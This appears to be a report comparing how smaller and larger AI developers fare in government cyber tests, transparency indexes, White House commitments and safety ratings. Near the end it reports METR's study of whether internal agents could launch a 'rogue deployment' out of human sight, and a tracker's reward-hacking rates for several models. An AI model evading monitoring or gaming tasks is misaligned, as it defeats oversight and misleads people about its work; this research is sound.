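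The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests included Opus 4.6, which has about the same cyber ability as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If Z.ai's precautions were as advanced as its model, GLM-5.2 should have refused about as many dangerous questions as Opus 4.6, but it seems to have refused far fewer, at least in biology. This is evidence that Z.ai, a smaller developer, is further behind on precautions than on model ability, though it comes from one model and mostly one subject.

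The comparison is uneven, though, because CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may run on its own service. The result may therefore make Z.ai's engineering look worse than it is. It probably also understates the danger from the released model, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released closed models did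 so in six or seven.

On a separate set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

It is unclear how the institutes accessed Kimi K3, but they probably used a hosted version. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted, and UK AISI had said it would run its usual tests once the weights were public. The results still came out four days before the weights were due, giving companies a short warning that anyone might soon be able to download a model that could attack small, weakly defended networks.

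### How rivalry with China affects CAISI's reports

CAISI carried out the 2025 evaluation under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which instructs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI dominating. With that mandate, CAISI has reasons to emphasise results that make Chinese models look weak or dangerous.

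The rivalry probably affects what CAISI tests more than the scores. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party positions it was tested on when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent when asked in English. The result is useful, but the test doesn't look for bias in favour of other governments. An evaluation designed to compare small developers with large ones would probably test other things instead.

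The scores themselves look fairer. CAISI checked that it had set up DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models correctly by reproducing some of the developers' own results. It also reports findings that don't support Lutnick's message. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

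CAISI's private findings cause a larger distortion. If it finds a dangerous weakness in an unreleased American model, the developer can fix it before anyone outside hears about it, but CAISI can publish a report if it finds the same weakness in a Chinese model. All five evaluations in the table above are of Chinese models and use American ones mainly for comparison. A reader who relied on these reports would see the worst results of three smaller developers and few of the worst results of the largest companies.

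The reports also contain little about smaller developers in other countries. They don't measure Mistral's or Cohere's models, so the gap they describe could exist because the developers are Chinese, because they are small or because they release weights openly. CAISI's one published comparison with a model from Alibaba, a large Chinese company, covered only censorship.

### Why smaller developers are missing from the agreements

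A smaller developer may have no agreement because it refused to be tested, but there is little evidence of refusals. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, which does not mean it turned down a government. The question of refusal may hardly arise for Chinese developers. CAISI's job includes assessing "adversary" AI, and a Chinese company would have obvious reasons not to give unreleased models to an American government laboratory, whatever it thinks about safety.

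Mistral has tested with state authorities, which makes it less likely that it refused. More likely, the institutes never asked most smaller developers, because they start with the most capable models. UK AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber ability when it came out. CAISI seems to choose the same way, since it described Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 each as the strongest of its kind at the time. A centre with $10 million a year can't test everyone, and a cautious tester would reasonably test a model from OpenAI before one from Cohere.

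Capability doesn't explain every choice, however. Microsoft has an agreement and Meta isn't named, although Meta has its own frontier model. CAISI's relations with particular companies, or the companies' interest in government contracts, may also matter. If smaller developers are missing because nobody asked them, their absence is weak evidence of how careful they are. Their customers still miss out on any improvements the testing produces.

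The institutes may also have tested some smaller developers without announcing it, since neither the American nor the British government names every model it tests. But a smaller company would usually have a reason to mention such a test. Cohere, for example, sells to businesses, and being able to say the government had tested its models would help it win customers in banking or health care. Mistral did mention its testing. A company's silence is therefore modest evidence that no test took place, unless the agreement or the classified setting prevented it from speaking.

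For most smaller developers outside China, the most likely explanation is that the institutes gave priority to stronger models. That could change quickly if smaller companies' models keep getting better at cyber tasks. The US government's new threshold seems designed to catch results like the cybersecurity ranking Mistral claims for its latest model.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

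On 29 September 2026 six companies, none of them a smaller developer, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for NVIDIA, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but aren't on the list.

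According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed in the one-page accord to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee review the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

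The companies have since promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the board committees should meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)).

The accord deals with auditors whom the companies choose themselves, not with government testing. Meta and NVIDIA signed it but are not among the five companies in CAISI's announcements, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the accord. No smaller developer appears in either group. The accord was signed at a White House meeting of technology leaders, so smaller developers may be missing from it only because they weren't invited. A smaller company could adopt all of the accord's promises, although an independent board committee and a permanent internal team would take up a larger share of its budget.

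Two of the signatories have gone further and promised to accept embedded evaluators, staff of outside organisations who examine a company's work from the inside. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the promise, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see some of what the ratings miss, such as whether staff follow the safety framework when a launch date is close.

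Embedded evaluators still depend on the company that gives them access. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their work, and NPR described possible conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess. A government body such as CAISI doesn't depend on developers for business, but it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. It can test open-weight models that are already public without permission, so smaller developers have the least power to restrict outside checks done after release.

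## Transparency scores and kept promises

Smaller developers have come at or near the bottom of most of the ratings so far, but two did much better on transparency. Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third out of 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, far ahead of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Writer is American, AI21 Labs is Israeli, and both sell AI to businesses.

"Foundation model" roughly means a general-purpose model, though the index also covers an image generator. Companies get points on the index for publishing information, much of which has little to do with severe risks.

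### How the index awards points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the people paid to produce it, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, such as its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Companies earn points for disclosing information, so a developer that publishes poor test results scores the same as one that publishes good ones.

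The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The companies saw their initial scores and could reply with corrections or new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

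A company can also earn some points by saying it doesn't have the information and naming who does. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, so it can name the cloud provider. This rule probably helps smaller companies, which are more likely to rent. Writer got full marks for usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Writer presumably earned some of those points by explaining that its business customers hold the data.

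The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two editions are hard to compare because the researchers made the test stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same.

### The scores of the 13 companies

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published for each topic. The first of these covers 17 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, and the second covers 26 on data, labour, computing power and energy.

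| Company | Group | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) | Risk and safeguards (of 17) | Data, labour and energy (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Giant | Company | 95 | 16 | 26 |
| Writer | Smaller | Company | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| AI21 Labs | Smaller | Company | 66 | 11 | 13 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers | 46 | 11 | 3 |
| Google | Giant | Company | 41 | 6 | 5 |
| Amazon | Giant | Company | 39 | 9 | 3 |
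| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Company | 35 | 12 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | Researchers | 32 | 2 | 7 |
| Meta | Giant | Company | 31 | 3 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Giant | Researchers | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral | Smaller | Researchers | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Image models only | Researchers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Borderline | Researchers | 14 | 0 | 1 |

One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the published average.

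The four smaller developers average 47, slightly more than the seven largest companies, which average 44.7. Without IBM, the other six large companies average only 36.3. But the smaller developers' average doesn't describe any of them well, since Writer and AI21 Labs average 69 while DeepSeek and Mistral average 25.

The transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades cover eight of the same companies and rank them in much the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean identical orders). DeepSeek is three places higher in the index and xAI is two places lower, while the other six differ by at most one place. So the smaller developers look better in the index mainly because it includes Writer and AI21 Labs, which neither the institute nor SaferAI rated.

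### Disclosures about severe risk

Writer and AI21 Labs lead OpenAI by 37 and 31 points, but none of that lead comes from the indicators on risk and safeguards. OpenAI scored 12 of 17 on those, while Writer scored 10 and AI21 Labs 11. Both small companies scored higher than Google (6) and Meta (3).

Almost half of Writer's lead over OpenAI, and more than a third of AI21 Labs', comes from disclosures about data, labour, computing power and energy. OpenAI earned one of the 26 points available on those subjects. It didn't name its computing provider, though it had named Microsoft Azure the year before. These disclosures matter to authors whose work ends up in training data, to the people who label that data and to anyone worried about electricity use, but they reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

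Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. AI21 Labs is a small company, while Google and Meta did not do this by the researchers' criteria. AI21 Labs also named the outside evaluators it had hired to assess risks, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work.

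These points don't all concern severe risks, though. For its risk evaluation, IBM reported scores on explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information, with no heading for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testing for offensive language can earn a developer the same point that OpenAI earns by testing for weapons. The 17 indicators therefore show that Writer and AI21 Labs are fairly open about whatever safety work they do, but not that they do as much as OpenAI on severe risks.

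### Size, business customers and willingness

Size doesn't seem to explain the transparency scores. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups. They class xAI as an established firm, but their 46.4 average matches the final scores only if xAI is left out. With xAI included, the established firms average 41.0 and the start-ups 40.4.

Size may affect what companies disclose more than how much. Five companies in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers that works on safety. They disclosed less than the other companies about how they build their models and slightly more about what happens after release. The researchers suggest that Forum members guard their methods more closely but have the resources to write more policies.

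Smaller companies may also have less reason for secrecy. Writer put the cost of building its model at $7 million to $8 million, and IBM estimated $10 million for its model. Google declined to publish how much computing power it had used because the figure could help competitors work out its approach. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. The companies that probably used the most computing power were also the least open about how much they used.

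The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues classed a company as a hybrid if it had both a consumer app in Google's Play Store and its own service for developers, and as business-focused if it had only the developer service. The four business-focused companies averaged 68, and the seven hybrids averaged 30.

A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about data and tests. But Amazon is also business-focused and scored 39, two points below Google. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, declined to take part. One of the companies that declined, which the researchers don't name, told them that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Business customers can also ask for documents privately, and the index wouldn't reflect that.

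The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. The gap is partly because a company can put unpublished information in its report. For 59 per cent of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. These companies still did better on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as model weights or terms of use, averaging 4.6 against 3.5, so they seem to be more open in general.

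All five companies filled in the form, so that can't explain why Writer and AI21 Labs scored higher than Google, Meta and OpenAI. AI21 Labs worked hard on its entry, and its score rose by 19 points after it saw the first results, more than any other company's. But even its starting score of 47 was higher than the final scores of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

By contrast, Mistral's and DeepSeek's low scores may partly reflect not taking part, as with the companies that ignored the AI Safety Index survey. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and scored 55. In 2025 it didn't, and its score fell to 18, but it had also switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report but lost only 5 points, probably in part because it answered the researchers at length after seeing its first scores.

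The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from CRFM, a Stanford research centre. Writer and AI21 Labs probably scored high mostly because they chose to be open, which is more worthwhile for them because they have business customers. Their scores are less informative about smaller developers in general, since Z.ai, another smaller developer, didn't reply to the researchers' invitation.

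### The 2023 promises to the White House

Under the Biden administration, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. These are separate from the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- try to provoke harmful behaviour in their own models before release, a practice called red-teaming
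- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The study used only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two authors independently scored each company and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the decisions. Agreement was lower than in the transparency index, largely because some promises were vague. For example, the companies promised to protect children, and Meta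 earned that point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

Two researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, worked on both the White House study and the index, and Wang and colleagues modelled the study's method on the index. Even so, OpenAI ranks first in the study and seventh in the index, and IBM's rankings are the reverse.

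| Company | Group | Signed | Score | Score without the watermarking commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2023 | 83% | 81% |
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | Giant | July 2023 | 77% | 73% |
| Microsoft | Giant | July 2023 | 73% | 69% |
| Amazon | Giant | July 2023 | 67% | 62% |
| Meta | Giant | July 2023 | 67% | 62% |
| IBM | Giant | September 2023 | 53% | 46% |
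| NVIDIA | Giant | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | Other | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | Other | September 2023 | 47% | 38% |
| Cohere | Smaller | September 2023 | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | Other | September 2023 | 40% | 31% |
| Inflection AI | Smaller | July 2023 | 37% | 27% |
| Adobe | Other | September 2023 | 37% | 27% |
| Stability AI | Other | September 2023 | 37% | 31% |
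| Apple | Other | July 2024 | 13% | 15% |

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent. The groups don't divide cleanly by company size, because the September group includes NVIDIA, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce, and the July group includes Inflection AI, then a start-up.

The gap is slightly wider when the companies are sorted into the groups used so far. Without Apple, the eight largest companies average 69 per cent, while Cohere and Inflection AI average 40 per cent. Two companies are a small sample, and Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the scoring. Apple, which is bigger than nearly all the others, came last, but it had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off. Including it lowers the largest companies' average to 63 per cent.

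Among the giants, the companies that signed later scored lower. IBM and NVIDIA averaged 52 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the four that signed in July 2023. This pattern didn't hold among the smaller developers, where Cohere signed in September and scored higher than Inflection AI, which signed in July.

### Differences in what the companies promised

The July and September signatories made slightly different promises. The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Cohere, which signed in September, therefore made a promise about each new model that beat its previous best, while Inflection AI, which signed in July, made one only about models that beat everyone's. On a strict reading, a July signatory whose models stayed behind the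 leaders had promised very little.

Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, whether or not the company's promise covered that model. Allowing for the difference in what companies had promised would excuse Inflection AI's low score more easily than Cohere's. It would also make the later group's average look worse, because those companies had made the broader promise.

The scoring also favours companies that don't build certain kinds of models. Companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images, such as Cohere, Inflection AI, IBM and Anthropic, automatically received all four points for watermarking. Palantir was the only company to receive full marks for protecting model weights, and it did so because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Without the watermarking commitment, the July group averages 64 per cent and the September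 group 37 per cent, and the gap between them grows from 24 to 28 points.

The rubric also favours the largest companies in how it scores information sharing. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum earned a company two points, and the Forum's six members at the time were the six highest scorers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). A small company without such an agreement had little chance of earning it. Leaving out these three indicators narrows the gap between the eight largest companies and the two smaller developers only from 29 to 25 points.

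Cohere did best in public reporting, scoring 71 per cent, the same as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI lost points for not fully describing its model's limitations and not listing appropriate uses. Cohere did both, but it didn't report any adversarial testing results or safety evaluations that covered severe risks. Cohere's report may be more useful to a buyer choosing a chatbot, but OpenAI's is more useful for judging severe risks.

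IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, like Cohere, left severe risks out of their published safety evaluations. They didn't earn the point because they hadn't covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The transparency index had given IBM credit for its risk evaluation, so the White House rubric was stricter on this subject.

### Missing evidence and broken promises

A low score in the White House study doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Cohere, for example, wrote that it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, but received no point for protecting model weights because it didn't mention the weights specifically. A high score is also limited evidence that the commitments made a difference,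 since companies may have taken the same steps without them.

Neither study involved testing a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Californian research non-profit FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four models, none of them from a smaller developer. Google's was one of the two weakest.

Asking companies for information can lead them to disclose more. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, including Cohere, Meta, IBM and NVIDIA. By the time Wan and colleagues finished their index, eight of its 13 companies had disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights. The researchers attribute part of the difference to their questions, which prompted some companies to publish details for the first time, though Cohere had turned down their invitation.

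## Which companies the raters leave out

The Transparency Index left out Cohere because it declined to take part, but scored Anthropic, Mistral and xAI even though they didn't submit reports either. So whether a company appears in a scorecard depends partly on the rater, and raters' choices have kept most smaller developers out. Six of the 14 smaller developers in the table below appear in none of the six main assessments of company practice.

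### How each rater picks its companies

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute focused on companies that have released the most capable models, or did so in the past and still invest in new ones. Its staff judged capability by the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between competing models' answers. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Companies that qualified for the previous edition seem to have had an advantage.

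DeepSeek didn't meet the capability standard because it had no model in the top ten on that date. The Future of Life Institute kept it for one more edition because of its investment in research towards superintelligence. Mistral is the only European company among the nine and probably owes its place to the rule about continents. So only Z.ai clearly seems to have qualified on capability. The institute's Summer 2025 edition included two smaller developers among seven companies, and that winter's edition included the same two among eight.

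AI Lab Watch had a looser rule for choosing companies. Its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had listed actions for frontier labs and "evaluated some frontier labs accordingly". By July 2025 the site scored seven companies, and DeepSeek was the only smaller developer among them (Stein-Perlman, 2025). DeepSeek scored 0 per cent for sharing information about risks, as did Meta and Microsoft.

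SaferAI rates the companies that kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers all twelve so that smaller companies' ideas can also inform best practice.

For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues looked for companies with prominent models, aiming for a mix of business types, regions and kinds of model. They excluded universities, non-profits and companies that had released no foundation model in 2025. They scored the seven companies that wrote reports and picked six others that had not: Anthropic and xAI for being at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe and Midjourney to represent image models.

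Z.ai and Stability AI never replied to the invitation. Cohere, 01.AI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Apple, Adobe and Baidu declined. One company, which the researchers don't name, said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

The previous edition also depended on personal contacts. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers didn't approach developers whose leaders they had no connection with, and these companies were often outside the United States and the Western hemisphere. Some companies may have been left out that year only because nobody on the team knew their leaders.

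The study of the 2023 White House commitments had the simplest rule, since it scored the 16 companies that had signed them.

### METR's four-company pilot

METR had more internal access to companies than any other rater, but it covered the fewest. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI.

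METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

No comparable study exists for a smaller developer. Agents running on weaker models would be less able to cause harm, but their opportunity to do so depends on how well the company monitors them, and outsiders know very little about monitoring at DeepSeek or Mistral. A developer with weaker agents and no monitoring might face as much risk as one with stronger agents and good monitoring.

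The way METR ran the pilot probably favoured large companies. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and it thanked staff at all four for their substantial effort. A developer with a few dozen engineers would find it harder to spare staff for this work. METR also let participants withdraw silently before they approved the use of their private information, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller developer joined and then left.

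The pilot would have been a poor basis for ranking even if it had included a smaller developer. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't think especially relevant. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Who is covered

The table below shows which developers each assessment covers. It uses the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, SaferAI's December 2025 scores, AI Lab Watch as of July 2025 and the 2025 Transparency Index. Developers with identical coverage share a row.

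The list also includes Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. At its launch, the company said it would build superintelligence before releasing any other product.

| Developer | Group | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | METR pilot | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index | White House study | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
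| Google, Meta | Giant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Microsoft | Giant | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | 3 |
| Amazon | Giant | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| NVIDIA | Giant | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Alibaba | Giant | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | 2 |
| IBM | Giant | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Samsung | Giant | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| xAI | Borderline | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | 4 |
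| G42, Naver | In-between | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | In-between | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | 3 |
| Mistral | Smaller | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | 2 |
| Cohere | Smaller | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Z.ai | Smaller | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Magic | Smaller | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| AI21 Labs, Writer | Smaller | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 |
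| Inflection AI | Smaller | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Smaller | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence | Smaller | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The ten largest companies appear in 3.6 assessments on average, and the 14 smaller developers in 0.9. Of the smaller developers, only DeepSeek, Mistral and Cohere appear in more than one, so we can rarely compare different raters' views of a smaller developer. The count of unrated developers is also a minimum, because the table leaves out small developers that neither signed the Seoul commitments nor attracted much attention.

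Some omissions are easy to justify. Safe Superintelligence has given raters almost nothing to assess, and 01.AI has moved away from training very large models. Leaving out Moonshot AI is harder to justify, because its Kimi K3 outperformed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the government cyber tests. The AI Safety Index covers Z.ai but not Moonshot AI, possibly because Z.ai was in the previous edition and Kimi K3 came out after the selection date.

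Organisations that test models do cover Moonshot AI. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, recently launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA were among the worst for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the tracker tests models rather than companies, its results don't show whether Moonshot AI has a safety team or what it would do if a test went badly before a release.

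### Rating only companies that publish

Leaving out companies with no framework makes the smaller companies look better. Magic and Cohere, along with G42 and Naver, which fall between the smaller and larger groups, average 13.3 per cent in SaferAI's ratings. Six other signatories of similar standing never published a framework, and counting them as zero lowers the average to 5.3 per cent across all ten.

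The same correction applies to the largest companies, because IBM and Samsung also signed in Seoul and have no score.

| How to treat signatories without a score | Smaller and in-between | Largest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 13.3% | 22.9% | 9.6 points |
| Count them as zero | 5.3% | 17.8% | 12.5 points |
| Give each of them Cohere's 8% | 10.1% | 19.6% | 9.5 points |

With zeros, the largest companies score more than three times as high as the smaller group, up from 1.7 times.

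Zero is arguably the right score for a missing document, since SaferAI gives 0 per cent to any criterion that a framework doesn't mention. But it is a worse estimate of what the companies do, and Mistral, for example, reports outside testing of its latest model. The last row of the table assumes that each missing company would have written a framework as thin as Cohere's, and the gap is then almost the same as in SaferAI's own scores. Correcting for the missing companies therefore matters a lot when judging which companies kept a promise, but perhaps very little when judging how careful they are.

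The Transparency Index has a similar problem. DeepSeek and Mistral, which didn't write reports, averaged 25 points, far below the two smaller developers that did. Three other smaller developers (Cohere, Z.ai and 01.AI) have no score. If each had scored 25, the average for smaller developers would fall from 47 to about 38. Microsoft and NVIDIA also have no score. If each had scored 36, the average for Anthropic and Alibaba, which didn't write reports either, the average for the largest companies would fall only from 45 to 43. The smaller developers would then be about 5 points behind the largest companies instead of 2 points ahead.

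### Rating only companies near the frontier

Selecting companies by capability can have the opposite effect and make smaller developers look more careless than they are. An invented example shows how.

Suppose every large company has a budget of 10 and every small company a budget of 2. In both groups, a third spend 5 per cent of their budget on safety, a third spend 15 per cent and a third spend 25 per cent. They spend the rest on making their models more capable. A rater includes only companies that spend at least 1.8 on capability, because only they have models near the frontier.

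| Budget | Safety share | Spent on capability | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 15% | 8.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 25% | 7.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5% | 1.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 15% | 1.7 | No |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | No |

The large companies in the sample spend an average of 15 per cent of their budgets on safety. The small ones spend 5 per cent, because only the least careful small companies can afford to reach the frontier. A reader of this scorecard would conclude that small companies spend a third as much of their budgets on safety as large ones, but the two groups are identical once the companies left out of the sample are included.

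In general, a company with budget *B* gets into the sample only if its safety share *s* satisfies

s ≤ 1 − T / B,

where *T* is the capability spending needed to get in. With *T* at 1.8, a large company can spend up to 82 per cent of its budget on safety and still qualify, but a small one can spend only 10 per cent. The size of the bias depends on how close the bar is to a small company's whole budget. If the bar falls to 1.6, the small companies in the sample average 10 per cent. At 1.4 they all get in, and the bias disappears.

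The example assumes that spending on safety does nothing for capability, which is too strong. Work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, and a company that sells to banks may win customers by being careful. Smaller developers can also reach the frontier cheaply by using other companies' published methods. But Arena may rank a cautious developer lower than its technical ability deserves if users vote against models that refuse requests.

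There is some evidence of this effect among real companies. Two of the five smaller signatories outside the AI Safety Index, Cohere and Magic, published safety frameworks, while neither of the two in the index, Mistral and Z.ai, did. The other three outside it (MiniMax, 01.AI and Inflection AI) did not publish one either, so being further from the frontier does not guarantee more care.

Among the largest companies, though, selection by capability seems to widen the gap with smaller developers. The AI Safety Index omits Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which average 17.3 per cent in SaferAI's ratings. The four large companies in both the index and the ratings (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) average 27 per cent. Adding the other three to the index would probably lower the largest companies' average and narrow the gap, even if the smaller developers' grades stayed the same.

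### Whether the raters' reasons hold up

The Future of Life Institute's rule makes sense for its purpose, because the most capable models pose the most severe risks and its panel can read only a limited amount. The rule is less suited to comparing developers by size, because the smaller developers it includes are there for being unusually capable or for being European, and neither trait makes them typical. The requirement for one company per continent brought in Mistral but can't bring in Cohere, because several other North American companies already qualify. The institute plans to add more companies and regions.

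SaferAI's ranking leaves out the six signatories that failed to publish a framework, since there is no document to score, and names them in a footnote. Cohere kept its promise to publish and came last, while Mistral broke the same promise and isn't ranked. A small company that cares about its reputation could reasonably decide to publish nothing. SaferAI could remove that incentive by listing the missing signatories at the bottom of its table, unscored and marked as having no framework.

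The Transparency Index has a comparable weakness. It scored companies that refused to write a report, but only the six its researchers considered most significant. A smaller developer is therefore more likely to avoid a bad score by refusing.

The amount of work involved explains much of the thin coverage. SaferAI's researchers wrote more than 8,000 words on each company they rated, and the 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year. A small organisation that added ten more companies might have to give up its next edition.

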